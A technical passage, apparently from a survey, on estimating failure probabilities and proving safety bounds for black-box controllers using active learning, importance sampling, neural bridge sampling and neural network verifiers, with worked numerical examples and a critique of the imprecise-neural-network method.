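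The entropy rule reduced this error by 24 per cent compared with the largest-uncertainty rule after 350 runs on an adaptive controller with two uncertain inputs. The reduction was 35 per cent with three inputs and 1,050 runs. It was 37 per cent after 500 runs on an autopilot with four uncertain inputs, which had to keep a turning aircraft within 35 feet of its initial altitude. By then the surrogate misclassified fewer than 3 per cent of about 940,000 conditions. The gains depended on refitting the kernel as data came in. When Quindlen and colleagues kept the kernel's initial settings, more runs sometimes increased the error.

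In *Active Learning for Estimating Reachable Sets for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Chakrabarty, Danielson and colleagues (2020) used a similar rule to estimate a backward reachable set, the set of initial states from which a system reaches a target region within a given time without breaking any limit on the way. In a test with two state variables, they began with 105 random runs and added ten batches of 100 chosen ones. They compared classifiers trained on these 1,105 runs with others trained on 10,000 random runs. For a neural network, the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure of classification quality for which 1 is perfect, was 0.960 with the 1,105 runs and 0.792 with the 10,000. The test points all lay near the set's true boundary, where the chosen runs were concentrated, so the comparison provides little evidence about accuracy elsewhere.

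In their second test, Chakrabarty and colleagues treated the weights of a neural network controller as unavailable. They estimated which starting states the controller could stabilise, using 40 initial runs and 100 chosen ones. They then simulated 1,000 fresh random starts inside the estimated set and reported that the results confirmed the estimate. If all 1,000 succeeded, the failure-free formula gives an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the failure probability, with 95 per cent confidence, for starts drawn from the same distribution. The 140 runs used for the estimate do not support such a bound, and the researchers offer no guarantee on the quality of the estimated set.

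### From boundary search to a deployment decision

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, combine boundary search with a statistical decision on whether to deploy a policy. They tested it on a simulated paper mill and a standard chemical-plant benchmark. Their selection rule maximises

−|μ(x) − h| + βσ(x) + γw(x),

where h is the pass mark for the score and w(x) measures how likely the condition x is in deployment compared with a uniform distribution. The last term directs runs to the parts of the boundary that the plant is likely to meet.

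The search took an average of 152 runs per policy, compared with 185 for a standard boundary rule, 280 for a method based on adaptive stress testing, and 320 for one based on an ensemble of networks. Searching near the boundary therefore accounts for most of the reduction relative to the ensemble, and the deployment term reduces the number of runs by a further 18 per cent.

A small neural network then predicts each policy's failure probability from the search results, and conformal prediction supplies a safety margin. The operator deploys the policy if the prediction plus the margin is at most 5 per cent and rejects it if the prediction alone exceeds 5 per cent. If only the prediction plus the margin exceeds 5 per cent, a conventional controller takes over. Of the policies deployed this way, 4.4 per cent were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent under the ensemble method.

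The search uses only a small share of the simulator runs. Setting the margin takes 500 calibration policies, each with fresh runs from the deployment distribution. Jang and colleagues consider 500 runs per policy enough to keep the noise in the resulting labels small, or 250,000 runs in total, though later policies can reuse the same calibration.

The guarantee also applies to a population of policies. It limits to 10 per cent the probability that a policy from the same source as the calibration policies is both unsafe and deployed. It does not cover a vendor's policy trained in some other way. If the operator deployed only half the policies in the population, the guarantee would still allow a fifth of those deployed to be unsafe. The results also depend on the assumed deployment distribution. When the actual conditions differed from it by 30 per cent, the share of unsafe deployments rose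 from 4.4 to 19.4 per cent.

### Why chosen runs give the wrong failure rate

Jang and colleagues need fresh runs because the search results cannot serve as calibration data. The argument has three premises:

1. Bounds based on failure counts or conformal prediction assume that the runs are independent draws from P, the distribution named in the guarantee.
2. A selection rule concentrates runs on certain initial states, and each choice depends on earlier results, so the runs are not independent draws from P.
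3. Failures and large surrogate errors are more common at some initial states than at others.

The proportion of failures among chosen runs depends on how the runs are selected as well as on the controller. Choosing more runs in the same way does not remove this bias.

Suppose that 2 per cent of ordinary starts fall in a strip of initial states near the boundary, and that half of these fail while all other starts succeed. The true failure rate is then 1 per cent. If a learner places 800 of its 1,000 runs in the strip, about 400 will fail, for an observed failure rate of 40 per cent. Chakrabarty and colleagues saw a similar shift in their first test, where the share of runs that met the requirement rose from about 7 per cent to nearly 50 per cent.

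A rate of 40 per cent makes the controller look worse than it is, but the bias can also make it look safer. Suppose that the surrogate is wrong by more than 2 metres for 10 per cent of ordinary starts, all at low speeds where it predicts no collision. If the learner places only 2 per cent of its runs there and the errors elsewhere are below 2 metres, the 95th percentile of the observed errors will also be below 2 metres. An interval of that width is supposed to cover 95 per cent of ordinary starts, but it misses at least 10 per cent of them.

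*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) formalizes this bias and distinguishes it from overfitting bias, which arises when a model's error is measured on its own training data. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains that the two tend to have opposite signs, because choosing difficult points raises the measured error and overfitting lowers it; they need not cancel.

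The objection applies to measuring error, but chosen runs are still good training data. Farquhar and colleagues found that correcting the bias while training neural networks could fail to help or could do harm.

### Fresh runs

The simplest fix is to end the search, freeze the surrogate and draw new runs independently from P. The number of new runs needed is the same as it would have been without the search.

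A failure count from fresh runs measures the controller, so it remains valid if the evaluator later changes the surrogate. Calibration errors apply only to the surrogate they were computed for, so the evaluator needs a new calibration set after adding the calibration runs to the training data and refitting.

Searching for failures first does not weaken the test on fresh runs. The search can only reject controllers, so a bad controller is no more likely to pass both stages than to pass the fresh runs alone. The search can also make the second stage unnecessary when a controller is plainly bad.

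### Known sampling weights

Importance sampling lets the evaluator favour initial states that are likely to lead to failure and correct for that choice afterwards. The evaluator draws initial states from a distribution Q and weights each run by w(x) = P(x)/Q(x). The estimated failure probability is the sum of the failed runs' weights divided by the total number of runs, N. This estimate is correct on average because multiplying the sampling density Q(x) by P(x)/Q(x) gives P(x).

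In the strip example, runs inside the strip have weight 0.02/0.80 = 0.025, and runs outside it have weight 0.98/0.20 = 4.9. The 400 failures give an estimated failure rate of 400 × 0.025/1,000, or 1 per cent, which is the true rate.

The evaluator must know Q, and Q must give some probability to every state that could fail under P. The three selection rules do not meet the second condition, because they always take the top-ranked state and give all others probability zero. Farquhar and colleagues suggest either choosing at random in a small fraction of rounds or drawing from a distribution that favours states the rule ranks highly. They also derive corrected weights for a learner that picks from a fixed pool without repeats, since the simple weights are wrong when the pool shrinks.

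Weights also add variance, as *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a study of rare outputs from language models, describes the worst case, in which Q rarely samples a region that matters under P and the weights there become extremely large. Suppose that, unknown to the learner, 0.1 per cent of ordinary starts lie outside the strip and fail. A thousand plain random runs have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one such failure. If 80 per cent of the runs are in the strip, the chance falls to 18 per cent, and each such failure that does appear adds 0.49 percentage points to the estimate.

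Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, limit the weights by drawing a fraction 1 − α of the runs from P itself. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − δ, the failure probability is at most

m + √(2V ln(2/δ)/N) + 7W ln(2/δ)/(3(N − 1)),

where m and V are the mean and variance of the results, each counted as its weight if the run failed and as zero otherwise. They first locate the failures with a Gaussian process and a boundary rule, then fix Q and draw new runs from it.

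In a test where one car had to brake behind another, the true failure probability was 0.845 per cent, and this bound approached it faster than the standard bound from plain sampling. For a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, the gain was small, and the surrogate missed some of the failing states. A million runs gave a bound of 1.38 per cent, compared with 1.43 per cent from plain sampling and a true rate of about 1.37 per cent.

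When no run fails, the weighted bound needs more runs than plain counting. With α = 0.5 and 95 per cent confidence, bounding the failure probability at 1 per cent takes 1,723 failure-free runs instead of 299. Importance sampling is therefore better suited to estimating how often a controller fails when it is already known to fail sometimes.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) applies importance sampling to the surrogate instead of the simulator. To train the surrogate, the algorithm selects states where the surrogate is uncertain, states near the predicted failure boundary, and random states from the predicted failure region. It weights all three selections by how likely each state is in operation. Sampling the surrogate takes so little computation that the evaluator can make the sampling noise very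 small. However, the surrogate's own error remains, and the estimate leaves out any failure region that the surrogate does not predict.

### Rare failures

If a controller fails once in 100,000 starts, random runs reveal almost nothing about where Q should concentrate. Several established methods therefore approach the failures in stages. One of them, subset simulation, breaks a rare event into a chain of more frequent ones (*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, 2025).

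Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, move a population of initial states from P towards the failures through a series of intermediate distributions. For a failure threshold of zero, distribution k has a density proportional to

P(x)·exp(−b_k · max(ψ(x), 0)).

With b = 0, this is P itself. As b increases, safe states lose density, and those with the highest scores lose the most, while failing states keep theirs. Each stage has four steps:

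1. Increase b until the average weight of the population, relative to the previous stage, falls to a set fraction, such as a tenth.
2. Resample the population in proportion to the weights.
3. Move each state through several random steps that preserve the new distribution, using the gradient of the score to find lower scores.
4. Estimate the ratio of the new distribution's total mass to the old one's.

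The procedure stops when a preset share of the population fails. The failure probability is the product of all the ratios and the share that fails at the end. The method also trains an invertible neural network at each stage to map the population to a standard normal distribution. This makes neighbouring distributions overlap more, which reduces the noise in the ratios.

With N states, K stages and T moves per stage, neural bridge sampling needs N(1 + KT + 2K) simulator runs. A test with 1,000 states, five stages and ten moves per stage would need 61,000 runs, and the experiments used between 50,000 and 100,000. In one experiment, a rocket had to land within 15 metres of the centre of a pad, with 100 inputs describing the wind. Plain sampling with 50 million runs gave a failure probability of 2.3 in 100,000. When both methods used the same number of runs, neural bridge sampling had a typical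 error of 10 per cent of that value, compared with 105 per cent for plain sampling.

Another experiment used a controller that other researchers had formally verified for a car starting at rest in a valley. When Sinha and colleagues added a small random initial velocity, the controller failed in 1.6 of every 100,000 starts. These failures did not contradict the proof, since the cars were no longer starting at rest. Neural bridge sampling estimated the failure rate with a typical error of 31 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for plain sampling. An older staged method did worse, at 74 per cent, because the failure region was irregularly shaped.

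The method requires a known P and the gradient of the score. A sealed simulator does not supply gradients, so for a car-racing task Sinha and colleagues computed them from a Gaussian process surrogate. Their formula for the error assumes a large population and enough moves to spread that population properly over each distribution. The method therefore gives an estimate but, unlike failure counting, no stated confidence at a fixed number of runs.

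### Bands that allow for adaptive choice

The Gaussian process band of Ghosh and colleagues already accounts for adaptive choice of runs, so the evaluator needs neither fresh runs nor weights to correct for it. However, the band depends on an assumed bound on the norm of the score function, which the chosen runs cannot confirm. Even with careful selection, the number of runs needed to raise the band's lower edge above zero can grow steeply with the number of inputs.

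### What a search proves on its own

Active learning can prove that the simulated system fails even without fresh runs, weights or a norm bound. A single failed run refutes any claim that the controller is safe from every initial state, however inaccurate the surrogate that led to the run was. It does not refute a guarantee that allows failures from 1 per cent of initial states, because the run may have started from one of those states.

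A search that finds no failure proves nothing about safety on its own. But it may have produced a more accurate surrogate, which gives narrower conformal intervals, or a better distribution for importance sampling. Both make a later guarantee tighter or achievable with fewer simulator runs, but the evaluator still has to obtain that guarantee by one of the other methods.

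## Proving a bound on the surrogate network

A neural network verifier needs the network's weights, which the vendor of a black-box controller withholds. The evaluator does have the surrogate's weights and can run the verifier on the surrogate instead. The evaluator also chooses the surrogate's size and type, and can build it from parts that verifiers handle well.

The surrogate network is usually built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes z, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and outputs max(z, 0). A unit is active if z is above zero and inactive if z is below zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the network's output is a linear function of its input, so a ReLU network consists of many linear pieces joined at their edges.

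### A network with two units

Take a surrogate with one input x between 0 and 1, perhaps a rescaled speed, and the predicted score

s(x) = 1 − 2·ReLU(x − 0.3) + 3·ReLU(x − 0.7).

The quickest way to bound the score is interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper bound through the network layer by layer. Since x − 0.3 lies between −0.3 and 0.7, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 0.7, and the second unit's output lies between 0 and 0.3. The score is lowest when the first output is as high as possible and the second is as low as possible, which gives 1 − 2 × 0.7 + 3 × 0 = −0.4.

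This bound is valid but too loose to prove safety. The first unit reaches 0.7 only at x = 1, while the second is zero only up to x = 0.7, so the two values never occur together. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes a general trade-off in which tighter bounds take more computation.

Splitting the problem by which units are active removes the pessimism:

| First unit | Second unit | Range of x | Score | Lowest score |
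|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 to 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Active | Inactive | 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.6 − 2x | 0.2, at x = 0.7 |
| Active | Active | 0.7 to 1 | x − 0.5 | 0.2, at x = 0.7 |
| Inactive | Active | None | – | – |

The exact minimum is 0.2, so the surrogate predicts no violation for any x from 0 to 1.

### Encoding the units as constraints

Two units have four patterns of activity, but forty have about a trillion. To avoid listing them all, a verifier can translate the network into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode a unit with input z and output y as follows, where l and u are known lower and upper limits on z:

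y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = z, and the first then requires z to be zero or more. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second then requires z to be zero or less. The constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly. A unit needs no variable a if its limits imply that it is always active or always inactive. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) uses a similar exact encoding to place surrogates inside larger optimisation problems.

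In the two-unit network, the solver minimises 1 − 2y₁ + 3y₂. It first lets each a take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves a linear program that it can solve quickly. The minimum of this relaxed problem is 0.02, at x = 0.7, where the relaxation allows the first unit to output 0.49 instead of the true 0.4. This bound already proves that the score is positive. To find the exact minimum, the solver sets a₁ to 0 and to 1 in separate branches, solves each, and drops any branch whose bound is no lower than a score it has already found.

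The limits l and u strongly affect this process. With l = −10 and u = 10 for both units, the encoding is still exact, but the relaxed minimum falls from 0.02 to −9.4, and the solver has to branch. Tjeng and colleagues therefore compute rough limits first and refine them only where a tighter limit could show that a unit never switches.

### Exact and approximate verifiers

An approximate verifier computes a set that contains all the network's possible outputs and perhaps some impossible ones. If the whole set is safe, so is the network. If part of it is unsafe, as with the interval bound of −0.4, the result is inconclusive. An exact verifier, given enough time, always returns either a proof or an input for which the network's output violates the requirement.

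The time can be very long, because deciding whether a ReLU network has such an input is NP-complete. A proposed input is quick to check, but a fast method for finding one in every network would also give a fast way to solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. One such problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values meets a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test networks that each encode a 3-SAT problem.

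Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and each condition becomes a unit. For the condition above, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if the condition is broken and 0 if it is met. One output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it equals 1 only if every condition is met. A second output rules out inputs other than 0 and 1. A fast exact verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve 3-SAT fast, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT. This difficulty concerns the worst case, however, and four of the competing verifiers solved all 100 of these test problems, which had up to 100 variables.

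With a time limit, Tjeng and colleagues point out, an exact verifier behaves like an approximate one and leaves some questions open. What it has proved by then depends on the regions it has finished. Suppose that a verifier applies interval bounds to the two-unit network and keeps halving the range of x wherever the bound is negative. After two splits it has these results:

- from 0 to 0.5, the score is at least 0.6;
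- from 0.5 to 0.75, it is at least 0.1;
- from 0.75 to 1, it is at least −0.25.

If the verifier runs out of time here, it will have proved that the surrogate's score is positive for x up to 0.75. Above that, it will have proved only that the score is at least −0.25, which neither proves safety nor suggests a violation. Splitting once more at 0.875 gives lower bounds of 0 and 0.125, which completes the proof that the score is never negative.

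### Sherlock

Sherlock, the verifier used with imprecise neural networks, dates from 2017. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, designed it to avoid solving one large integer program from scratch. To find a lower bound, it alternates between a quick local search and a global one:

1. From a starting input, follow the gradient downhill until the score stops falling.
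2. Ask an integer-programming solver whether any input scores lower than this by at least a tolerance δ.
3. If there is one, return to step 1 from that input. If there is none, report the current score minus δ.

In the two-unit network, a local search started at x = 0.1 stops at once because the score is constant at 1 around that point. The solver might then return x = 0.5, with a score of 0.6, and the local search would follow the slope down to 0.2 at x = 0.7. With δ = 0.001, the value Sherlock used, the solver would find no input that scores 0.199 or less, so the reported bound would be 0.199, which is valid and within δ of the true minimum.

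On a laptop, Sherlock took just under ten minutes to find the output range of a trained network with two inputs and 1,500 units. Random networks with ten inputs and 250 units were much harder. When half the possible connections were present, Sherlock solved none of 100 such networks within 20 minutes each.

### What current verifiers can handle

Verifiers have improved greatly since then. Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition, whose main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a requirement and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 per cent of them, proving the requirement in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It encloses each unit between two straight lines and passes these through the network on a graphics processor, which is faster than solving a linear program. It also adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bound. In the two-unit network,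 changing the slope of the second unit's lower line from 0 to the best value, 7/15, raises the bound from −0.4 to 0.02. If the bound is still too loose, the tool splits the problem into cases.

Vibecheck came a close second, with 92 per cent. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and the competition recorded no incorrect results for it.

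The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, as α,β-CROWN's results on some of the test sets show:

| Test set | Network inputs | Weights | Inputs covered by the requirement | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | The whole state space | 12 of 12 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17,000–67 million | The whole square from −2 to 2 | 32 of 32 |
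| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | Ranges of aircraft states | 186 of 186 |
| Large image classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | Changes to the pixels of one image | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | Slight changes to one image | 123 of 200 |

The image classifier example does not show that a surrogate with 138 million weights would be verifiable, because the classifier's requirements cover only slight changes to a single image, under which many units may never switch. Tjeng and colleagues measured how much this helps on a network that reads handwritten digits. A problem took an average of 3.5 seconds and 2 cases when they computed the limits l and u for slight changes to one image, compared with 58 seconds and 650 cases when they computed the limits for all possible images.

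A surrogate needs a bound over all of X₀, so the first two rows are a closer match. The control certificates are the best comparison, because the lattice networks have a special structure known to allow fast verification. The certificates have a few thousand weights and at most six inputs, and a robot with dozens of state variables is well beyond that size. The evaluator can make verification easier by training a smaller surrogate, but a smaller one may fit the runs less well.

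### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs, and eight of the thirteen tools in the competition gave incorrect results. These included missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false claims of safety. α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect result, NeuralSAT 94 and nnenum 58. An early version of Agate gave 955, partly because a late bug spoiled the counterexamples it reported.

False claims of safety are more dangerous than false counterexamples and harder to detect, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no equally simple check for a proof. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the next best, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. But the benchmark's designers had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, and warn that the set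 may not expose faulty verifiers. The organisers also use networks with known answers or deliberately hidden counterexamples, which can catch a false claim.

Some tools can return a verdict of "safe" without proving it. SobolBox samples the network and searches near the most extreme outputs, and its developer calls its verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". NNV can fall back on conformal prediction, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee. An evaluator who needs a proof has to check which method produced the verdict.

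Rounding causes a different kind of error. Many verifiers use exact real arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds at every step, so an output very close to the limit can fall on either side of it. This hardly matters for a minimum of 0.2, but a minimum of 0.00001 would need a verifier that accounts for rounding, as PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor.

One remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program can check. For the two-unit network, such a proof would list the four activity patterns and justify each one. In the impossible pattern, the first unit requires x ≤ 0.3 and the second requires −x ≤ −0.7. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −0.4, a contradiction. In the pattern where only the first unit is active, doubling x ≤ 0.7 gives 2x ≤ 1.4, so the score 1.6 − 2x is at least 0.2. The checker only has to multiply, add and confirm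 that the patterns cover every case. The Farkas lemma guarantees that any contradictory set of linear inequalities has a proof like the one for the impossible pattern.

Marabou, another verifier, produces proofs of this form. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes each proof as a tree that copies the verifier's search, together with the tighter limits the verifier derived during that search. The first checkers for these proofs were written in C++ and could contain errors, including rounding errors. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) rewrote the checker in a language with a built-in theorem prover, which let them prove that the checker is correct.

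Most verification results still come without a checkable proof. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs in the competition as a longer-term goal, so accepting most of the 2026 results means trusting the tools. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) notes that verifiers with probabilistic guarantees do not yet produce such proofs, and that doing so will require formal libraries for probability theory.

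### When the input distribution is only partly known

An evaluator may also want to know how often the surrogate's score falls below some level, which depends on the distribution of the initial states. When this distribution is only partly known, the method in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of such a score. Both bounds hold for every distribution consistent with what is known.

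For a single input, the evaluator divides the range into intervals and states a lowest and highest probability for each. In the two-unit network, the score is 0.3 or less when x is between 0.65 and 0.8. Suppose that between 5 and 10 per cent of starts have x from 0.6 to 0.7, and between 5 and 15 per cent have x from 0.7 to 0.8. All the starts in the second interval score 0.3 or less, so the probability of such a score is at least 5 per cent. Some or all of the starts in the first interval may also score that low, so the upper bound is the sum of the two highest probabilities, 25 per cent.

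When there are several inputs, the evaluator may also not know how they depend on one another. The braking car that collides at gaps below 51 metres and speeds above 23 m/s fails in one start in 700 if gap and speed are independent and uniform. If drivers who follow closely also tend to drive fast, the failure rate can be much higher. If the evaluator knows only that each quantity is uniform, the rate could be anywhere from zero to 2 per cent, the share of starts with a short gap. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues represent partial knowledge of the dependence with upper and lower limits on the copula, the function that links the separate distributions into a joint one. They then carry these limits through each layer together with the intervals.

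The resulting probabilities describe the surrogate's scores, not the simulated ones.

### From the surrogate to the controller

A correct proof from a verifier holds for the surrogate on every input in the chosen set. It establishes nothing about the controller until the evaluator has bounded the surrogate error.

If the surrogate's error is at most E at every initial state, the true score is at least the verified minimum minus E. For the two-unit network, an error of up to 0.25 would allow a violation, with a true score of 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05, even if the proof about the surrogate is correct. With an error of at most 0.15, the true score would be at least 0.05. The error bound has to cover the whole range of initial states, including those where the surrogate predicts a score well above zero. At x = 0.1 the prediction is 1, but an undetected error of 1.2 there would also hide a violation.

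Verifiers sometimes replace the network they are checking with another one. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes proving a requirement on a simplified network, then proving separately that the simplified network's outputs include all those of the original. The second proof is possible because the weights of both networks are known. An evaluator of a black-box controller doesn't have the controller's weights and has to rely on simulator runs instead of the second proof.

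If the verifier finds an initial state where the surrogate predicts a violation, the evaluator can simulate it. In a simulator without randomness, one run shows whether the controller fails there or the surrogate is wrong. If the surrogate is wrong, the run becomes new training data. If the surrogate's minimum is positive, meaning it predicts no violations, runs cannot confirm this in the same way, so the evaluator has to bound the surrogate's error. Conformal prediction does this for most initial states drawn from one distribution, but a bound for every initial state needs a further assumption, such as a known Lipschitz constant.

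## Joining the three components with an imprecise neural network

Dutta and colleagues first released their method in 2023 and presented it at the HSCC conference on hybrid systems in 2025. They try to bound the surrogate error through training. They train several networks together, simulate where the networks disagree most, and subtract a fixed allowance from the lowest prediction the verifier finds. According to their theorem, the result holds for a family of distributions. The argument works for one distribution under a strong assumption about training, but the step to a family contains an error.

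### An interval from several networks

An imprecise neural network consists of k networks, f₁ to f_k, that all predict the score from the initial state. At each state x, their highest and lowest outputs form an interval:

U(x) = max f_i(x) and L(x) = min f_i(x), taken over i = 1, …, k.

The width of the imprecise network at x is U(x) − L(x). Dutta and colleagues used three networks, each with two layers of 50 ReLU units.

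In an ordinary ensemble, each network learns to predict the score on its own. Here a single loss function trains the interval as a whole. For a run with score y, the loss is

max(y − U, 0)² + max(L − y, 0)² + β(U − L).

The squared terms are zero when the score lies inside the interval and otherwise grow with its distance from the interval. The last term penalises width, since without it the networks could make the interval wide enough to contain every score. The evaluator sets the tightness parameter, β. With β = 0.1 and a score of 5 metres, an interval from 3 to 4 has a loss of 1.1. An interval from 4 to 7 is three times as wide but contains the score, so its loss is only 0.3.

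This loss comes from *Interval Neural Networks* by Oala, Heiss and colleagues (2020), who wanted to show doctors which parts of a reconstructed medical image were unreliable. Their network gives every weight a lower and an upper value and carries the resulting intervals through the layers, whereas Dutta and colleagues combine ordinary networks. Oala and colleagues found that the intervals contained 89 per cent of the true values when the network sharpened a blurred one-dimensional signal, and 76 per cent on scans from a patient not included in the training data. The intervals alone therefore fall short of 95 per cent coverage, so the guarantee needs an extra allowance on each side.

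Dutta and colleagues give two reasons for using the width to measure uncertainty. Networks with random starting weights tend to disagree where there are no runs, and the width has some properties expected of an uncertainty measure, such as never being negative and falling to zero when the networks agree. These are good reasons to rank initial states by width, but they do not bound the surrogate error.

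### Finding the widest interval

The algorithm of Dutta and colleagues has five steps:

1. Simulate 200 initial states from X₀ and train the imprecise network on the results.
2. Use the verifier Sherlock to find the state x* where the width is greatest.
3. Draw 200 states uniformly from a box around x*, in which no component of the state differs from that of x* by more than δ, and simulate them.
4. Add these runs to the data and retrain the networks.
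5. After 20 rounds of steps 2 to 4, use Sherlock to find the lowest value of L over the explored set, subtract λβ, and report the result as the guaranteed score ε.

This takes 4,200 runs in total. The explored set starts as all of X₀, and each round adds a box to it, so the final minimum covers every initial state in the range.

Sherlock optimises the output of one network, and the width combines the outputs of several. However, subtracting the smallest of several numbers from the largest gives the largest of all their pairwise differences, so

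max over x of [U(x) − L(x)] = max over i and j of { max over x of [f_i(x) − f_j(x)] }.

The difference f_i − f_j is a ReLU network, made by placing the two networks side by side and subtracting one output from the other. With the sizes used here, it has 200 units. The difference is zero when i = j, which leaves k(k − 1) ordered pairs, or six problems for k = 3.

For illustration, let x be a speed rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let the three networks be the straight lines f₁ = 10 − 8x, f₂ = 10 − 10x and f₃ = 9 − 5x. The six problems are:

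| Difference | Formula | Greatest value | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ − f₂ | 2x | 2 | x = 1 |
| f₂ − f₁ | −2x | 0 | x = 0 |
| f₁ − f₃ | 1 − 3x | 1 | x = 0 |
| f₃ − f₁ | 3x − 1 | 2 | x = 1 |
| f₂ − f₃ | 1 − 5x | 1 | x = 0 |
| f₃ − f₂ | 5x − 1 | 4 | x = 1 |

The greatest width is 4, at x = 1, so the next box of runs goes there. Step 5 has to solve only three problems, because the minimum of L is the lowest of the three networks' minima. In the example, the minimum of L is 0, which f₂ reaches at x = 1.

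Dutta and colleagues limited each search for the greatest width to 5,000 seconds. An unfinished search may return a state where the width is not the greatest, but this only makes the learning less efficient. If the search in step 5 runs out of time, the lowest output found may be above the true minimum, so the evaluator must instead use the lower bound that the solver has proved.

### The bound for one distribution

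Suppose the simulator is random. For now, assume that the score y from each initial state follows a single known distribution and that training finds the values of U and L that minimize expected loss.

Raising U by a small amount h adds βh to the expected loss through the width penalty. It also reduces the squared term by about 2h times the mean overshoot, where the overshoot is the distance by which the score exceeds U, or zero if it does not. At the minimum these two effects cancel, and the same argument applies to L, so

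E[max(y − U, 0)] = β/2 and E[max(L − y, 0)] = β/2.

Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative, with mean m, reaches a level t with probability at most m/t. The overshoot above U therefore reaches λβ with probability at most

(β/2) / (λβ) = 1/(2λ).

The same holds below L. Adding the two probabilities shows that the score lies between L − λβ and U + λβ with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. For λ = 20, this bound is 95 per cent.

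If the scores at a state vary little compared with β, the two conditions would put L above U, which the definition does not allow. In that case, the networks all output the mean score, the mean overshoot on each side is at most β/2, and the bound still holds.

Oala and colleagues proved this result on average over inputs drawn from the training distribution. The interval can therefore contain the score 95 per cent of the time on average and still usually miss it at some states. Applying Markov's inequality a second time limits how common these states are. States where the score falls outside the enlarged interval with probability above r make up at most 1/(λr) of the distribution. With λ = 20 and r = 0.5, this limit is 10 per cent.

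A safety guarantee needs only the lower bound on the score. The score falls below L − λβ with probability at most 1/(2λ), so λ = 10 would be enough for 95 per cent and would halve the allowance.

Even so, the allowance can be larger than necessary. Suppose that sensor noise makes the score of a braking car vary uniformly between 0 and 10 metres, so the car never collides. With β = 0.1, the loss is lowest at L = 1 and U = 9. With λ = 20, the allowance is 2 metres and the guaranteed score is −1, which does not show that the car is safe. Reducing β to 0.00625 gives L = 0.25, an allowance of 0.125 and a guaranteed score of 0.125. An evaluator who does not know the distribution cannot work out the best β this way. Oala and colleagues suggest a value close to the mean absolute error of the network whose uncertainty is being estimated.

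### Training on 4,200 runs

The proof assumes that the networks minimise the expected loss over the whole distribution, but training can only reduce the average loss on the recorded runs. With 47 inputs, three networks of this size have about 15,000 weights in total, more than three times the number of runs, so they may fit the recorded scores closely and still be wrong on other runs.

The allowance λβ doesn't correct for this, because it depends only on two numbers the evaluator chooses. In conformal prediction, by contrast, the calibration runs determine the width of the interval. In the earlier example where three networks agreed on a safe stop and were all wrong by more than 24 metres, β = 0.001 and λ = 20 would give an allowance of 2 centimetres.

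For a simulator without randomness, the theorem's assumption already includes most of what an evaluator wants to establish. The loss is never negative, and it is zero only if all the networks return exactly the simulated score. If networks can represent the score function, minimising the expected loss therefore means reproducing that function at practically every state the distribution can produce. With such a surrogate, the evaluator would need no allowance.

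Small networks may be unable to reproduce the score exactly, which leaves a different gap in the proof. The condition on the mean overshoot requires that training can raise U without changing L. The interval network of Oala and colleagues allows this because its last layer has separate upper and lower constants. In an ensemble, the network with the highest output at one speed may have the lowest output at another, so raising its constant raises U at the first speed and L at the second. The mean overshoot may then differ from β/2 once training has settled.

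An evaluator can avoid all these questions by fixing ε and then testing it on 59 new runs. If none scores below ε, the failure-free formula gives the 95 per cent guarantee with 95 per cent confidence, whether ε came from an imprecise network or from a guess.

### When the distribution of scores is uncertain

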